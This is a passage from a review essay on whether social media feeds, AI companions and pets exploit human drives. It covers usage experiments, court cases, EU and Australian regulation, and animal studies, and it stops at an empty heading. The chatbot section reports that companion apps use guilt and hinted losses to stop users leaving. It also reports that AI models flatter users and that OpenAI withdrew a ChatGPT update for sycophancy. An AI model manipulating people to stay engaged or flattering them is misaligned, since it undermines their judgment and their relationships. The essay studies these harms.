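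In May 2026 ScienceBlog reported on a review of 40 experiments whose average effects ranged from small to indistinguishable from zero. In eight of the experiments people felt worse, for instance because they were lonelier. Most participants knew which group they were in and had heard for years that social media is bad for them, which should have made a benefit easier to find. One critic quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence* replied that the trials were short and used adult students, not adolescents. The critic put more trust in a 2026 court ruling that held Meta and YouTube responsible for addictive design. However, a ruling about a company's design, even if correct, doesn't establish how much the design affects the average user.

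A small average is also compatible with a large effect on a few people. An improvement of 0.06 could mean that everyone felt very slightly better, or that one person in ten improved by 0.6, more than twice the average benefit of psychological treatment, while the other nine felt no different. Allcott and colleagues found no significant difference between heavier and lighter users, which is some evidence against the idea that a few heavy users account for the whole effect. Their result for young women on Instagram suggests that the effect may still be concentrated in some users, but researchers need to repeat it with the comparison specified beforehand.

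### Telling habit from a failure of self-control

Mood is a poor measure of hijacking because a cheerful person can still use an app far more than they would choose to. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measures overuse directly, treating addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation means that using something today increases the demand for it tomorrow, while a self-control problem means that people use more today than they would have chosen in advance. Either can occur without the other. For example, someone who plays the piano every evening may have a strong habit and no wish to play less.

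In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these. The researchers then ran two lotteries, so each participant could receive a bonus, a tool for setting limits, both or neither.

The researchers used the bonus to measure habit formation. They announced it three weeks before it started, and it paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. If using the apps didn't form a habit, people would return to their usual use as soon as the payments stopped.

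| Three-week period | Reduction in the bonus group, minutes a day |
|---|---|
| After the announcement, before payments | 5 |
| During payments | 56 |
| Just after payments | 19 |
| The next three weeks | 12 |

People continued to use the apps less for at least six weeks after the financial incentive ended, as we would expect if a habit had weakened.

To measure self-control, the experiment let participants set a daily limit for each app, starting the next day. The phone then blocked the app when they reached the limit. Most could get more time, but many of them had to wait for it. Someone with perfect self-control would gain nothing from such a tool, because they could stop without it. Yet in the final weeks, 78% of those offered it were still using limits tight enough to restrict their normal use. On average, participants gave up $4.20 for three weeks of access to the limits. The limits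 reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks.

### How the estimate reaches 31 percent

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song combined the two results to estimate how much people would use the apps in the long run if they had no self-control problems. In the first three weeks, limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day, which they took as the amount that temptation adds directly. Temptation also adds to use indirectly, because each extra minute strengthens the habit.

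The bonus shows by how much. A reduction of 56 minutes led to one of 19 minutes in the next period, so each minute carried over as 19/56, or 0.34 minutes. In the period after that, the 19 minutes would account for 0.34 × 19 = 6.5 of the 12-minute reduction. The other 5.5 must come directly from the paid weeks, which is 0.10 for each of the original 56 minutes. If the habit keeps fading at this rate, a minute of use adds about 0.49 minutes in total to later use. That extra use feeds the habit in turn:

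total effect = 24.3 + 11.9 + 5.8 + 2.9 + … = 24.3/(1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

Since participants started at 153 minutes, self-control problems account for 48/153, or 31%, of their use.

The estimate's weak point is that nobody observed a 48-minute reduction. If the model were right, the effect of the limits should have grown as habits weakened, but it shrank to 19 minutes by the last week. The researchers note this tension and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits. On the other hand, the limits may not have removed all temptation, and most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried gave more than 31%. The 31% is a reasonable extrapolation from the measured 16%. About half of the time the limits saved went to other apps.

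Small sums of money were enough to counter the pull of the apps. A charge of $1.09 an hour would have reduced use to the level people would choose in advance, according to the model. Participants gave up more than a third of their use for $2.50 an hour, whereas Olds's rats crossed an electrified grid to get brain stimulation.

Participants also predicted their own use fairly well. Those with neither the bonus nor the limits underestimated their future use by only 6 minutes a day, so Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that users correctly predict their visits was roughly right here. People also correctly predicted that the bonus would have lasting effects, but they hardly cut down in the three weeks before it started, even though doing so would have made the bonus easier to earn.

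Participants varied widely around this average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary of the experiment, reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. It adds that short videos have become much more popular since 2020, so current feeds may be harder to resist. The researchers also guided participants through setting limits that matched their own stated ideals, so an unexplained setting on a phone would probably reduce use less.

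People can overuse social media and still benefit from it. The same summary estimates that overuse costs about $20 billion a year across the United States, while individual platforms provide benefits worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year. The estimated value of those benefits depends on how it is measured.

### Students who would rather the app didn't exist

Economists can value a free app by finding out how much someone would need to be paid to give it up. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) object in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that this method assumes everyone else keeps using the app. If an app makes life worse for people who aren't on it, users may be willing to pay a lot to stay on it even if they gain nothing from its existence.

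In an experiment with real money at stake, college students who used TikTok and Instagram wanted to be paid to quit while others stayed, but many would have paid for everyone to quit, themselves included. By the standard measure, both platforms made students better off, but they made students worse off once the harm to non-users was counted.

The same student can rationally give both answers, even though they sound contradictory. Suppose a student values a month in each of three situations as follows, where a month in which nobody has the app is worth zero.

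| Situation | Value to the student |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses the app | $0 |
| The student and their friends all use it | −$20 |
| Only the friends use it | −$70 |

If only the student left, they would go from −$20 to −$70, so they would want at least $50 to do it. If everyone left, the student would go from −$20 to $0, so they would pay up to $20 for that. The standard measure records only the $50 and counts it as a benefit of the app.

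A classmate who really enjoys the app might value the same situations at $0, $30 and −$20. This student would also want $50 to quit the app alone, but would want $30 to accept a world without it. Since both students would want the same $50, we can't use that amount to tell which of them the app is good for.

Neither student has a self-control problem, and even the one in the trap understands their position. The app relies on that student's wish to belong, but it hasn't changed that wish or made them value the app for its own sake. They are stuck because their friends use it. A time limit on one phone wouldn't help, but a rule covering the whole group, such as an age limit, might.

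This matters for the deactivation trials too, because they take people off an app while their friends stay on it. For the first student, that means moving to the worst row of the table, so the trials could miss much of the benefit of everyone leaving together. Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 gives some evidence, because whole campuses got access at once. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin estimated that it worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 40% more than the improvement from leaving Facebook in 2020. But Facebook had no news feed then, and college students aren't typical users, so the difference could have other causes.

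The students' answers also depend on what they imagine doing without the app. People who deactivated spent most of the time they saved on similar apps. If a whole campus left TikTok for another video feed, the students might be paying to end up in the same trap on a different app.

### What the trials reach on the four degrees

Of the four degrees of hijacking, the evidence is strongest for time. Many people use these apps more than they would choose to and accept help to cut down. There is also some evidence for wanting, since people given the bonus or the limits reported less mindless use and less difficulty putting the phone down. None of the trials tested whether urges grow over the years while enjoyment stays flat. The habit in *Digital Addiction* faded substantially within weeks, which is hard to reconcile with lasting sensitisation of the kind Robinson and Berridge describe for drugs.

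The closest evidence on goals is the collective trap, in which people arrange their social lives around a platform they would rather be without. It shows how much a platform can shape people's choices without changing what they ultimately care about. The people who paid for limits also seem to have kept the values they endorsed, since they gave up money to act on them.

In *Digital Addiction*, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount, and their answer is harder to interpret. Most of them may be right, but someone whose values had changed to suit the app would say the same. The study's questions covered mood and phone use, not what people valued.

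Taking an app away from adults for a few weeks also can't reverse what it may have done over many years, so these trials provide little evidence about long-term effects. Someone who got their first account at eleven may have formed friendships, ambitions and a sense of what counts as success around social media, and no trial here compares them with a similar child who grew up without an account. The trials don't provide much evidence about the heaviest users either, who may have refused the payment or never installed the blocking app.

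A trial of whether social media changes the values people endorse would need to last much longer. Researchers could ask groups of friends what matters most to them, pay randomly chosen groups to leave a social media app together for a year, and then ask everyone again. Those who had left could also say whether they now endorsed their old priorities, knowing how the app had shaped them.

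## Observation of social media feeds and AI companions in use

Trials that take an app away can't show what drew people to it, so researchers study that through records of ordinary use, such as when people posted, how many likes they got and what their feeds showed them. These records can cover years instead of weeks, and they include heavy users who might never join a trial. But likes aren't assigned at random in ordinary use, so the better studies add an experiment.

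### Likes and the next post

In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) modelled posting pictures as behaviour repeated for rewards, like a rat pressing a lever. They analysed over a million posts by about 4,000 people on Instagram and three forums for men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening.

Their model assumes that people choose how long to wait before posting again. Posting again quickly takes effort, because they need a new picture. Waiting means missing the likes that another post would have brought. After each post, the person compares the likes they got with what they expected, taking into account the effort and the missed likes. The prediction error then changes their expectations and how long they wait next time.

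Suppose the effort of posting again is as bad for someone as losing 16 likes if they post after a day, 8 if they wait two days, and so on. The table adds this effort to the likes they miss by waiting.

| Days between posts | Cost of effort | Total cost at 4 likes a day | Total cost at 16 likes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 34 | 40 |
| 1 | 16 | 20 | 32 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 40 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 68 |

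The person does best to post every two days at 4 likes a day and daily at 16. The model therefore predicts that people will post more often when likes come in faster.

The model described about 70% of the Instagram users better than one in which likes made no difference. When a user's recent rate of likes was high, they waited about 18% less time between posts, a difference of roughly eight hours. On the forums, the difference ranged from 8% to 18%.

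Likes and posting could also rise together for other reasons, such as a holiday that gives people both good pictures and free time. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. The researchers gave each post 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, supposedly from other participants. People waited about 11% longer between posts when they got fewer likes.

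Likes have a modest effect on behaviour. The average number of likes more than tripled between the two conditions, but posting sped up by only about a tenth.

People with more followers also seemed to get less out of each additional like. They may have had enough approval, in which case the drive weakens once satisfied, as hunger does. Or they may have built up a tolerance and now need more likes for the same satisfaction. Posting times can't show which explanation is right.

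*A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) added habit to the model of reward learning. In the new model, a purely habitual user keeps posting at their recent pace no matter how many likes they get. Among 2,696 Twitter users, a mixture of reward learning and habit fitted the data better than either alone, and better than Lindström and colleagues' model. The most frequent posters were more habitual, although the association was weak. Younger people and women adjusted more to likes. The researchers found no link between how people learned from likes and how happy they were.

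If this is right, we can't assume that the people who post most are trying hardest to get likes, because some of them may barely notice the likes any more.

### Learning to be outraged

Likes can also affect what people post. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) used software to detect moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. People whose outrage earned more likes and shares were more likely to express outrage later. Two experiments with 240 participants in total had similar results. Feedback had less effect in politically extreme networks, where people could already see that outrage was normal and expressed it too.

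Social media also tends to reward outrage. *Morality in the anthropocene*, a 2024 review, argues that the urge to punish wrongdoers suited small groups whose members depended on each other, and that endless feeds of outrageous content exploit that urge. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* reports that in another study by Brady and others, each word that was both moral and emotional raised a tweet's expected retweets by about 20%.

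People can express outrage without feeling it, though. Someone may have learned what their followers enjoy, as a comedian learns which jokes work. Choosing their causes by what gets shared would be a deeper change, but we can't tell from tweets alone whether that happens.

### Comparing a feed with what users wanted

The platform also affects the feedback people get, because it decides who sees each post. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking with those users would have seen in reverse chronological order. The ranking showed users more emotionally charged tweets and more hostility towards the other political side. Users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side, and they didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm had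 picked.

This is direct evidence of the problem Kleinberg and colleagues described in theory, in which a platform mistakes what people do for what they want. But the evidence covers only political tweets on one platform, and a chronological feed isn't neutral either, since it favours whoever posts most.

Milli and colleagues also considered a feed ranked by what users said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more tweets that agreed with the user's existing views. People may sincerely prefer tweets they agree with, so ranking by stated preferences could reduce hostility but worsen echo chambers.

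### Features that keep people scrolling

Ranking is only one part of what regulators now call "addictive design". Isola (2026) notes in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* that the term still has no precise definition, and applies it to a whole service that combines design features, user data and algorithms to keep people using it as long as possible.

Endless scroll and autoplay remove the stopping points at which someone might decide to do something else. Notifications bring people back when they weren't thinking about the app. Streaks, such as Snapchat's count of consecutive days two friends have messaged each other, make people lose something if they miss a day. The friend will notice too, so streaks use the wish to be liked particularly directly.

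*Variable rewards* arrive unpredictably, like a slot machine's payouts. A user scrolling through a feed doesn't know when the next good video will come. Isola argues that this uncertainty makes people more likely to continue and can gradually weaken their ability to stop. The posting studies don't test this claim. In Lindström and colleagues' experiment, the number of likes was about equally unpredictable in both conditions, and only the average number differed.

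In October 2024, NPR reported on internal TikTok documents exposed by faulty redactions in a Kentucky lawsuit. TikTok had tested a time-limit tool for teenagers, and their average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The phone-enforced limits in *Digital Addiction* reduced use by 22 minutes a day.

In November 2025, Reuters reported on court filings about Project Mercury, a 2020 Meta experiment. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and says its method was flawed. The company concluded internally that negative media coverage had tainted the results, but some staff privately said the findings were valid.

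### What the courts decided

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley. She had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. She testified that she got an emotional "rush" from likes and notifications, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. A majority of the jurors decided that the companies had designed their platforms negligently and failed to warn users. They awarded her $6 million, with Meta responsible for 70%. Both companies said they would appeal, and in June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports.

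Kaley's lawyers had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her problems, not that social media was the main cause. The judge also told jurors to ignore the content she had seen, because American law shields platforms from liability for what users post. Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* reports both rules. It also reports that YouTube, in its defence, cited company data in which Kaley had averaged one minute a day on YouTube Shorts, its endless feed of short videos.

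The verdict concerns one person, so it doesn't conflict with the small average effects in the trials. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* that reviews have also found only small associations between social media use and adolescent mental health.

Most other cases have ended without a finding about design. TikTok and Snap settled with Kaley before her trial. In September, TikTok agreed to pay Alabama at least $100 million and introduce time limits for teenagers. According to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript*, American settlements now total billions of dollars, with no admission of wrongdoing. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, but that was for breaking child exploitation laws.

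### The European Union's case against the feed

Under the Digital Services Act, large platforms have to assess and reduce the risks their services create. If they don't, the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of annual turnover, even if no injured person has sued. The Commission issued three sets of findings about addictive design or feeds in 2026.

| Month | Platform | Main objection | Changes the Commission wants |
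|---|---|---|---|
| February | TikTok | Endless scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations encourage compulsive use | Disable endless scroll over time and add effective breaks, including at night |
| July | Facebook and Instagram | Similar features, with time reminders that users can easily dismiss | Significant changes to the design |
| November | TikTok | The feed leads people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, for example about weight loss | Rely more on users' explicit preferences and stop using viewing time to pick videos |

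Computer Weekly's *European Commission* covers the February findings, and *Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive design' may violate European law, EU Commission finds* (Duffy, 2026) covers those from July. All three are preliminary, and the companies dispute them. TikTok called the latest "fundamentally inaccurate", according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026).

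The November demand goes furthest because it concerns what the algorithm learns from. According to AFP's *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026), the Commission found that pressing "not interested" might not be enough to change the feed. A platform that learned from that button instead of viewing time would be much closer to the alternative that Milli and colleagues considered, including its possible drawback.

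The Commission has also proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would let users switch off features such as endless scroll. Several members of the European Parliament want those features off by default, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. They have a point, since people who struggle to put down their phones may never find the setting.

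### Australia's age limit

An age limit should help with the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues described, in which students stay on an app because their friends do. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts.

The main evidence so far is the government's own evaluation, the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026). Its main analysis follows 803 children aged 10 to 15, according to CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership*. The table also uses figures from the evaluation reported in Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia's Social Media Ban* and Insights' *Ten Months Logged Out?* (2026).

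| | Before the limit | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children using social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children using messaging apps daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Children who agree that most kids their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who agree that kids without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
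| Parents unaware that their child had used it in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, but most were still using social media, so this isn't a fair test of life without it. Half of those who kept an account said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age.

Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents and also found little change, according to the university's *Australia's social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026). Central FM's *Worrying study shows Australia's social media ban has made no meaningful difference* reports that daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds but didn't change among 12- and 13-year-olds. Some adolescents used other people's accounts or created fake ones. Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's Ban,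 Youth Still Use Social Media Daily* adds that the study relied on adolescents' own reports of their use, which are often inaccurate.

The change in what children believe about their peers may matter more than the number of accounts. If fewer children think everyone else is on social media, each of them loses less by staying off it. Still, a seven-point fall in the fear of missing out is small, and months of publicity about the law could have changed how children answered. Parliament passed tougher enforcement rules in September, so later surveys may be a better test of the law.

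### Chatbots as company

A social media feed mostly passes on attention from other people, whereas an AI companion, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner, supplies the attention itself. The companion is always available and needs nothing in return, though its designers can make it appear to have needs.

Companionship accounts for a small share of general chatbot use. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection and 0.4% were games or role-play. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so this estimate amounts to more than a million people.

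Talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness, at least briefly. De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), found that it reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, but watching videos didn't help. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the benefit. Participants who used the companion daily for a week kept getting this relief.

In a longer trial, researchers from OpenAI and MIT asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The voices seemed to have some advantages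 over text, but these were smaller among heavy users.

People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. This result attracted the most attention, but the researchers randomised the kind of chatbot, not the amount of use, and lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether having one makes people lonelier.

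### Goodbyes and flattery

Some companion apps make it hard to leave a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular apps. In about four in ten cases, the chatbot replied with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. One app, designed for wellbeing, never did this, so companion apps don't have to use these tactics.

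In experiments with 3,300 adults, chatbot replies meant to keep people from leaving increased their engagement after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the increase, rather than enjoyment. The replies also made people more likely to say they would quit the app. This is one of the clearest cases in this field of engagement rising without pleasure, although replying out of anger is quite different from craving.

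The proposed Digital Fairness Act would also cover chatbots that encourage people to keep talking, according to Centrum.cz's *Evropský návrh chce omezit praktiky nutící uživatele trávit na internetu více času*.

AI models often flatter users, and users tend to like it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, a flattering model made people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again.

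A company that trains a chatbot on its users' approval should therefore expect it to become more flattering. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days of releasing it because the model had become too agreeable. The company said that an added training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The chatbot learned from these ratings much as Lindström's Instagram users learned from likes what their followers would reward.

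### Do chatbots replace friends?

Loneliness may work like hunger, as a signal that prompts people to seek company. If so, a chatbot could act like saccharin, relieving the signal without meeting the need behind it. Someone who feels less lonely after an hour with an AI companion has less reason to phone a friend, but someone with nobody to phone loses nothing and may gain the confidence to meet people.

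In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, more said it had stimulated their relationships with people than said it had displaced them (Maples et al., 2024). But these students had chosen to use the app, and those who did badly may have stopped using it before the survey. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that a chatbot could also make someone lose a friend by persuading them not to apologise.

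Australia's age limit for social media offers a small test of whether children swap feeds for chatbots. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that children's use of AI chatbots did not change significantly after the limit, though they messaged each other more. But most children kept using social media, so few had much social media time to replace.

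To properly test whether AI companions change how often people see their friends, researchers would have to give companions to a random half of a large group for a year and compare the two halves. The effect probably depends on how many friends people already have.

### Telling wanting and goals from heavy use

Usage records measure time very well. According to Commission figures reported in TRT World's *EU asks TikTok to change 'addictive design', Snapchat next on radar*, 7% of children aged 12 to 15 in the EU spend four to five hours a day on TikTok. But this doesn't establish whether they crave it, enjoy it or have nothing else to do. Light use doesn't rule out a problem either, since someone can spend all day resisting an app and open it for one minute.

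Some patterns in the records are better evidence of wanting, such as reopening an app seconds after closing it, or repeatedly deleting and reinstalling it. Even these could be habit, which needs no urge. To distinguish wanting from habit, researchers could ask people at random moments how much they want to open the app, and then, after they use it, how much they enjoyed it. If the urge grew over months while the enjoyment didn't, that would look like the sensitisation that Robinson and Berridge describe.

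Most evidence about users' goals lies outside the app. Suppose two people each spend Friday evening talking to an AI companion. One had no plans, and the other cancelled dinner with a friend. The company's records would look the same for both, but only the second evening suggests that the app has begun to change how someone lives.

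## Studies of pets and the drive to care for infants

Owners spend time and money on dogs partly because dogs trigger feelings that evolved for children. People even turn down dinner invitations because of a dog, but hardly anyone concludes that the dog has hijacked their values. Dogs have lived with people for perhaps 30,000 years, so we can see how this redirected care affects owners over whole lifetimes, which we can't yet do with social media feeds or chatbots.

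### The social parasite hypothesis

In *Why do people love their pets?* (1997), the psychologist John Archer asks why people love pets when natural selection should have worked against it, since an animal that devotes itself to another species should leave fewer descendants than one that doesn't. He argues that pets manipulate responses that evolved for human relationships, mainly those between parent and child. An infant-like appearance attracts the owner at first. Later, the relationship stays satisfying because the owner attributes thoughts and feelings to the animal. Some owners get more satisfaction from a pet than from people, because the pet offers a kind of unconditional relationship that people rarely do.

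Archer's article for general readers, *Reigning cats and dogs*, adds that owners who are attached to a pet keep caring for it even if it drains resources from their human relatives. The Independent's *Pets may be after more than affection* (1997) reported the idea, calling it "social parasitism".

Calling pets parasites, like cuckoo chicks, implies both that they trigger a response meant for children and that this harms their owners. It's possible to accept the first claim and reject the second. A warbler that raises a cuckoo loses its own brood, but many dog owners also raise children.

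James Serpell, who studies relations between people and animals, has long argued that owners get real companionship in return, which would make the relationship mutual. In Sun Journal's *Why do we love pets?* (2018), the biologist John Bradshaw calls pet-keeping an intrinsic part of human nature, with deep evolutionary roots. Clive Wynne, who studies dogs at Arizona State University, also rejects the theory that pets have "hoodwinked us", according to another Sun Journal article.

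The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams thinks our love of baby animals is probably spillover from mechanisms that evolved for dealing with people, much like the appeal of pornography. On this view, pets need not have evolved to exploit us. A kitten has big eyes because it is a young mammal, and we happen to like big eyes. Archer's comparison of pets with parasites would be much stronger if pets had acquired signals that work specifically on people, and several studies have looked for them.

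### Infant-like features

In 1943 the zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that certain features make adults want to look after an infant. These features include a large head, a high forehead, big eyes set low in the face, round cheeks and short, thick limbs. Many young animals and some adult dogs share them.

Melanie Glocker and colleagues tested the idea in 2009 by altering the proportions of babies' faces in photographs. The 122 students who rated the pictures found the more infant-like versions cuter and felt more inclined to care for those babies. In a second experiment, with 16 women who had no children, the more infant-like faces produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens, the dopamine-rich region where surgeons placed some of the electrodes described earlier. Marta Borgi and colleagues later found that children aged three to six also preferred dog and cat faces altered to look more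 infant-like.

These experiments are better evidence than Tinbergen's gull experiments that exaggerating a feature strengthens the response. But they measured brief reactions to photographs, and finding a stranger's baby cute doesn't usually lead people to take on its care.

Scientific American's *Why Do We Have Pets?* describes an experiment in which students did a fiddly task with tweezers faster and more dexterously after looking at pictures of cute baby animals. The article concludes that baby animals exploit the same instincts as human infants. That is plausible, but to show that the response is the same, the experiment would also need to include pictures of human babies. The article also mentions that people keep tarantulas, so cuteness can't be the whole explanation for pets.

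### Gaze and oxytocin

Oxytocin is a hormone involved in the bond between mothers and infants. In 2015, Miho Nagasawa and colleagues measured it in the urine of dogs and their owners before and after they spent 30 minutes together. It rose in the dogs that gazed at their owners longest, and in those dogs' owners. It did not rise in hand-reared wolves or their owners. The researchers proposed that a loop had evolved during domestication, in which a dog's gaze raises its owner's oxytocin, the owner becomes more affectionate, and the affection raises the dog's oxytocin. A commentary published with the study in *Science* was titled *Dogs hijack the human bonding pathway*.

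Other researchers soon questioned the result in two commentaries that both reused the original paper's title, *Oxytocin-Gaze Positive Loop and the Coevolution of Human-Dog Bonds*. Fiset and Plourde (2015) point out that all the dogs were adults, so they could have learned that gazing brings rewards. At least one member of the original research team also took part with his own two dogs, although participants weren't supposed to know the purpose of the experiment.

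Kekecs, Szollosi and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the data and found that the owner's sex mattered more than the animal's species. Oxytocin tended to rise in women but not in men, whether they owned a dog or a wolf, and women made up 82% of the dog owners but only 55% of the wolf owners. The sample of 28 dogs and 11 wolves was also too small for the comparison. Even if gazing had the same effect with wolves as with dogs, a sample of 11 wolves would have missed it 71% of the time.

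*The Role of Oxytocin in the Dog–Owner Relationship* (Marshall-Pescini, Schaebs and colleagues, 2019) reports a later experiment that didn't find the rise. On different days, 20 women spent 15 minutes cuddling their own dog, a dog they knew only slightly, or a furry toy dog. Their oxytocin didn't increase overall in any condition, and what they cuddled made no clear difference. Responses varied a lot, so 20 women may have been too few to detect a small effect.

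Wirobski, Range and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Life experience rather than domestication accounts for dogs' increased oxytocin release* that dogs' own oxytocin response comes from how they have lived, not from their ancestry. People may well feel closer to a dog that looks at them, but the evidence that dogs evolved a special hormonal mechanism for gaining human affection is weak.

### Puppy-dog eyes

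When a dog raises its inner eyebrows, it looks sad, and its eyes seem bigger, which makes it look younger. Kaminski, Waller and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs*, dissected six dogs and four wolves and found that the muscle responsible was well developed in dogs but barely present in wolves. They also filmed 27 shelter dogs and nine wolves for about two minutes each as a stranger stood in front of them. The typical dog raised its eyebrows ten times and the typical wolf twice, and only dogs made the most intense movements. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that shelter dogs that raised their inner eyebrows more often were adopted sooner.

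Kaminski and colleagues concluded that people had bred dogs for the expression, perhaps without realising it. But we have to look at other relatives of dogs and wolves to know whether dogs gained the muscle or wolves lost it. Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues found a well-developed version in coyotes in *Coyotes can do 'puppy dog eyes' too* (2024). In *Beyond Domestication* (2026), de Souza-Junior, Souza and colleagues found the muscle in all 12 animals they dissected from four South American species, including the maned wolf. The ancestors of the South American species separated from those of dogs and wolves nine or ten million years ago, so the muscle is probably much older than domestication and wolves probably lost it.

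Domestication may still have changed how the muscle works. De Souza-Junior and colleagues cite evidence that dogs' facial muscles have more fast-acting fibres than wolves' do. They also cite an experiment in which dogs raised their eyebrows more often when no person was present, and 94% of the movements coincided with eye movements. Dogs that seem to plead by raising their eyebrows may therefore just be looking up.

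This weakens the claim that dogs evolved the expression to exploit us, but people choosing a dog at a shelter still respond to the sad face, whatever purpose the muscle originally served in coyotes.

### The cry in a purr

Cats seem to have an audible equivalent. Karen McComb, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, began studying purrs because of her own cat, Pepo (University of Sussex, 2009). Her team had ten owners record their cats purring when the cats wanted food and when they were relaxed. Discover's *Your Cat Controls You With an Un-Ignorable Purr* explains that a cat can produce a low purr and a higher-pitched cry at the same time.

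The researchers played the recordings to 50 people, many of whom had no cat, and the listeners judged purrs with a more pronounced cry to be more urgent. The team then removed only the cry from some recordings, and listeners found the edited purrs less urgent. This is good evidence that the cry itself made the purrs sound more urgent.

The university describes the purr as irresistible and suggests that it exploits our tendency to nurture offspring. The experiment measured how urgent the sound seemed, but didn't test whether it made people feed a cat or whether the response is specifically parental. People also find smoke alarms urgent, so urgency alone doesn't show a parental response. If a cat learns which purr gets it fed, its owner has helped to train it, much as users' clicks train a recommendation feed.

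### Mothers viewing their child and their dog

The most direct comparison between children and pets comes from *Patterns of Brain Activation when Mothers View Their Own Child and Dog* (Stoeckel, Palley et al., 2014). The researchers scanned the brains of 14 women who had a child aged two to ten and had owned a dog for at least two years. Each woman saw photographs of her own child and dog and of an unfamiliar child and dog.

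The mothers rated pictures of their own child and dog as similarly pleasant. Both activated many of the same brain regions, including the amygdala and areas involved in reward and recognising faces. But only pictures of the child clearly activated a midbrain region rich in dopamine neurons. Pictures of the dog produced more activity in a region that processes faces. According to Borgi and Cirulli's *Pet Face* (2016), the researchers' explanation is that faces matter more between people and dogs because they can't talk to each other.

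The midbrain result doesn't establish a clear division between loving a child and being fond of a dog. When the researchers compared each picture with a blank screen, the midbrain response was statistically significant for the child but not for the dog. When they compared the child and the dog directly, they found no significant difference in the midbrain. Kekecs and colleagues criticised Nagasawa's team for inferring a difference in much the same way.

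The overlap in brain activity also doesn't mean that a mother loves her dog the way she loves her child, because one brain region can take part in many different feelings. Her brain's response to photographs can't show which of the two she would save from a fire. The study fits Archer's view that pets engage some of the mechanisms of parenting, but it included no fathers, childless owners or babies.

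### Do pets take the place of children?

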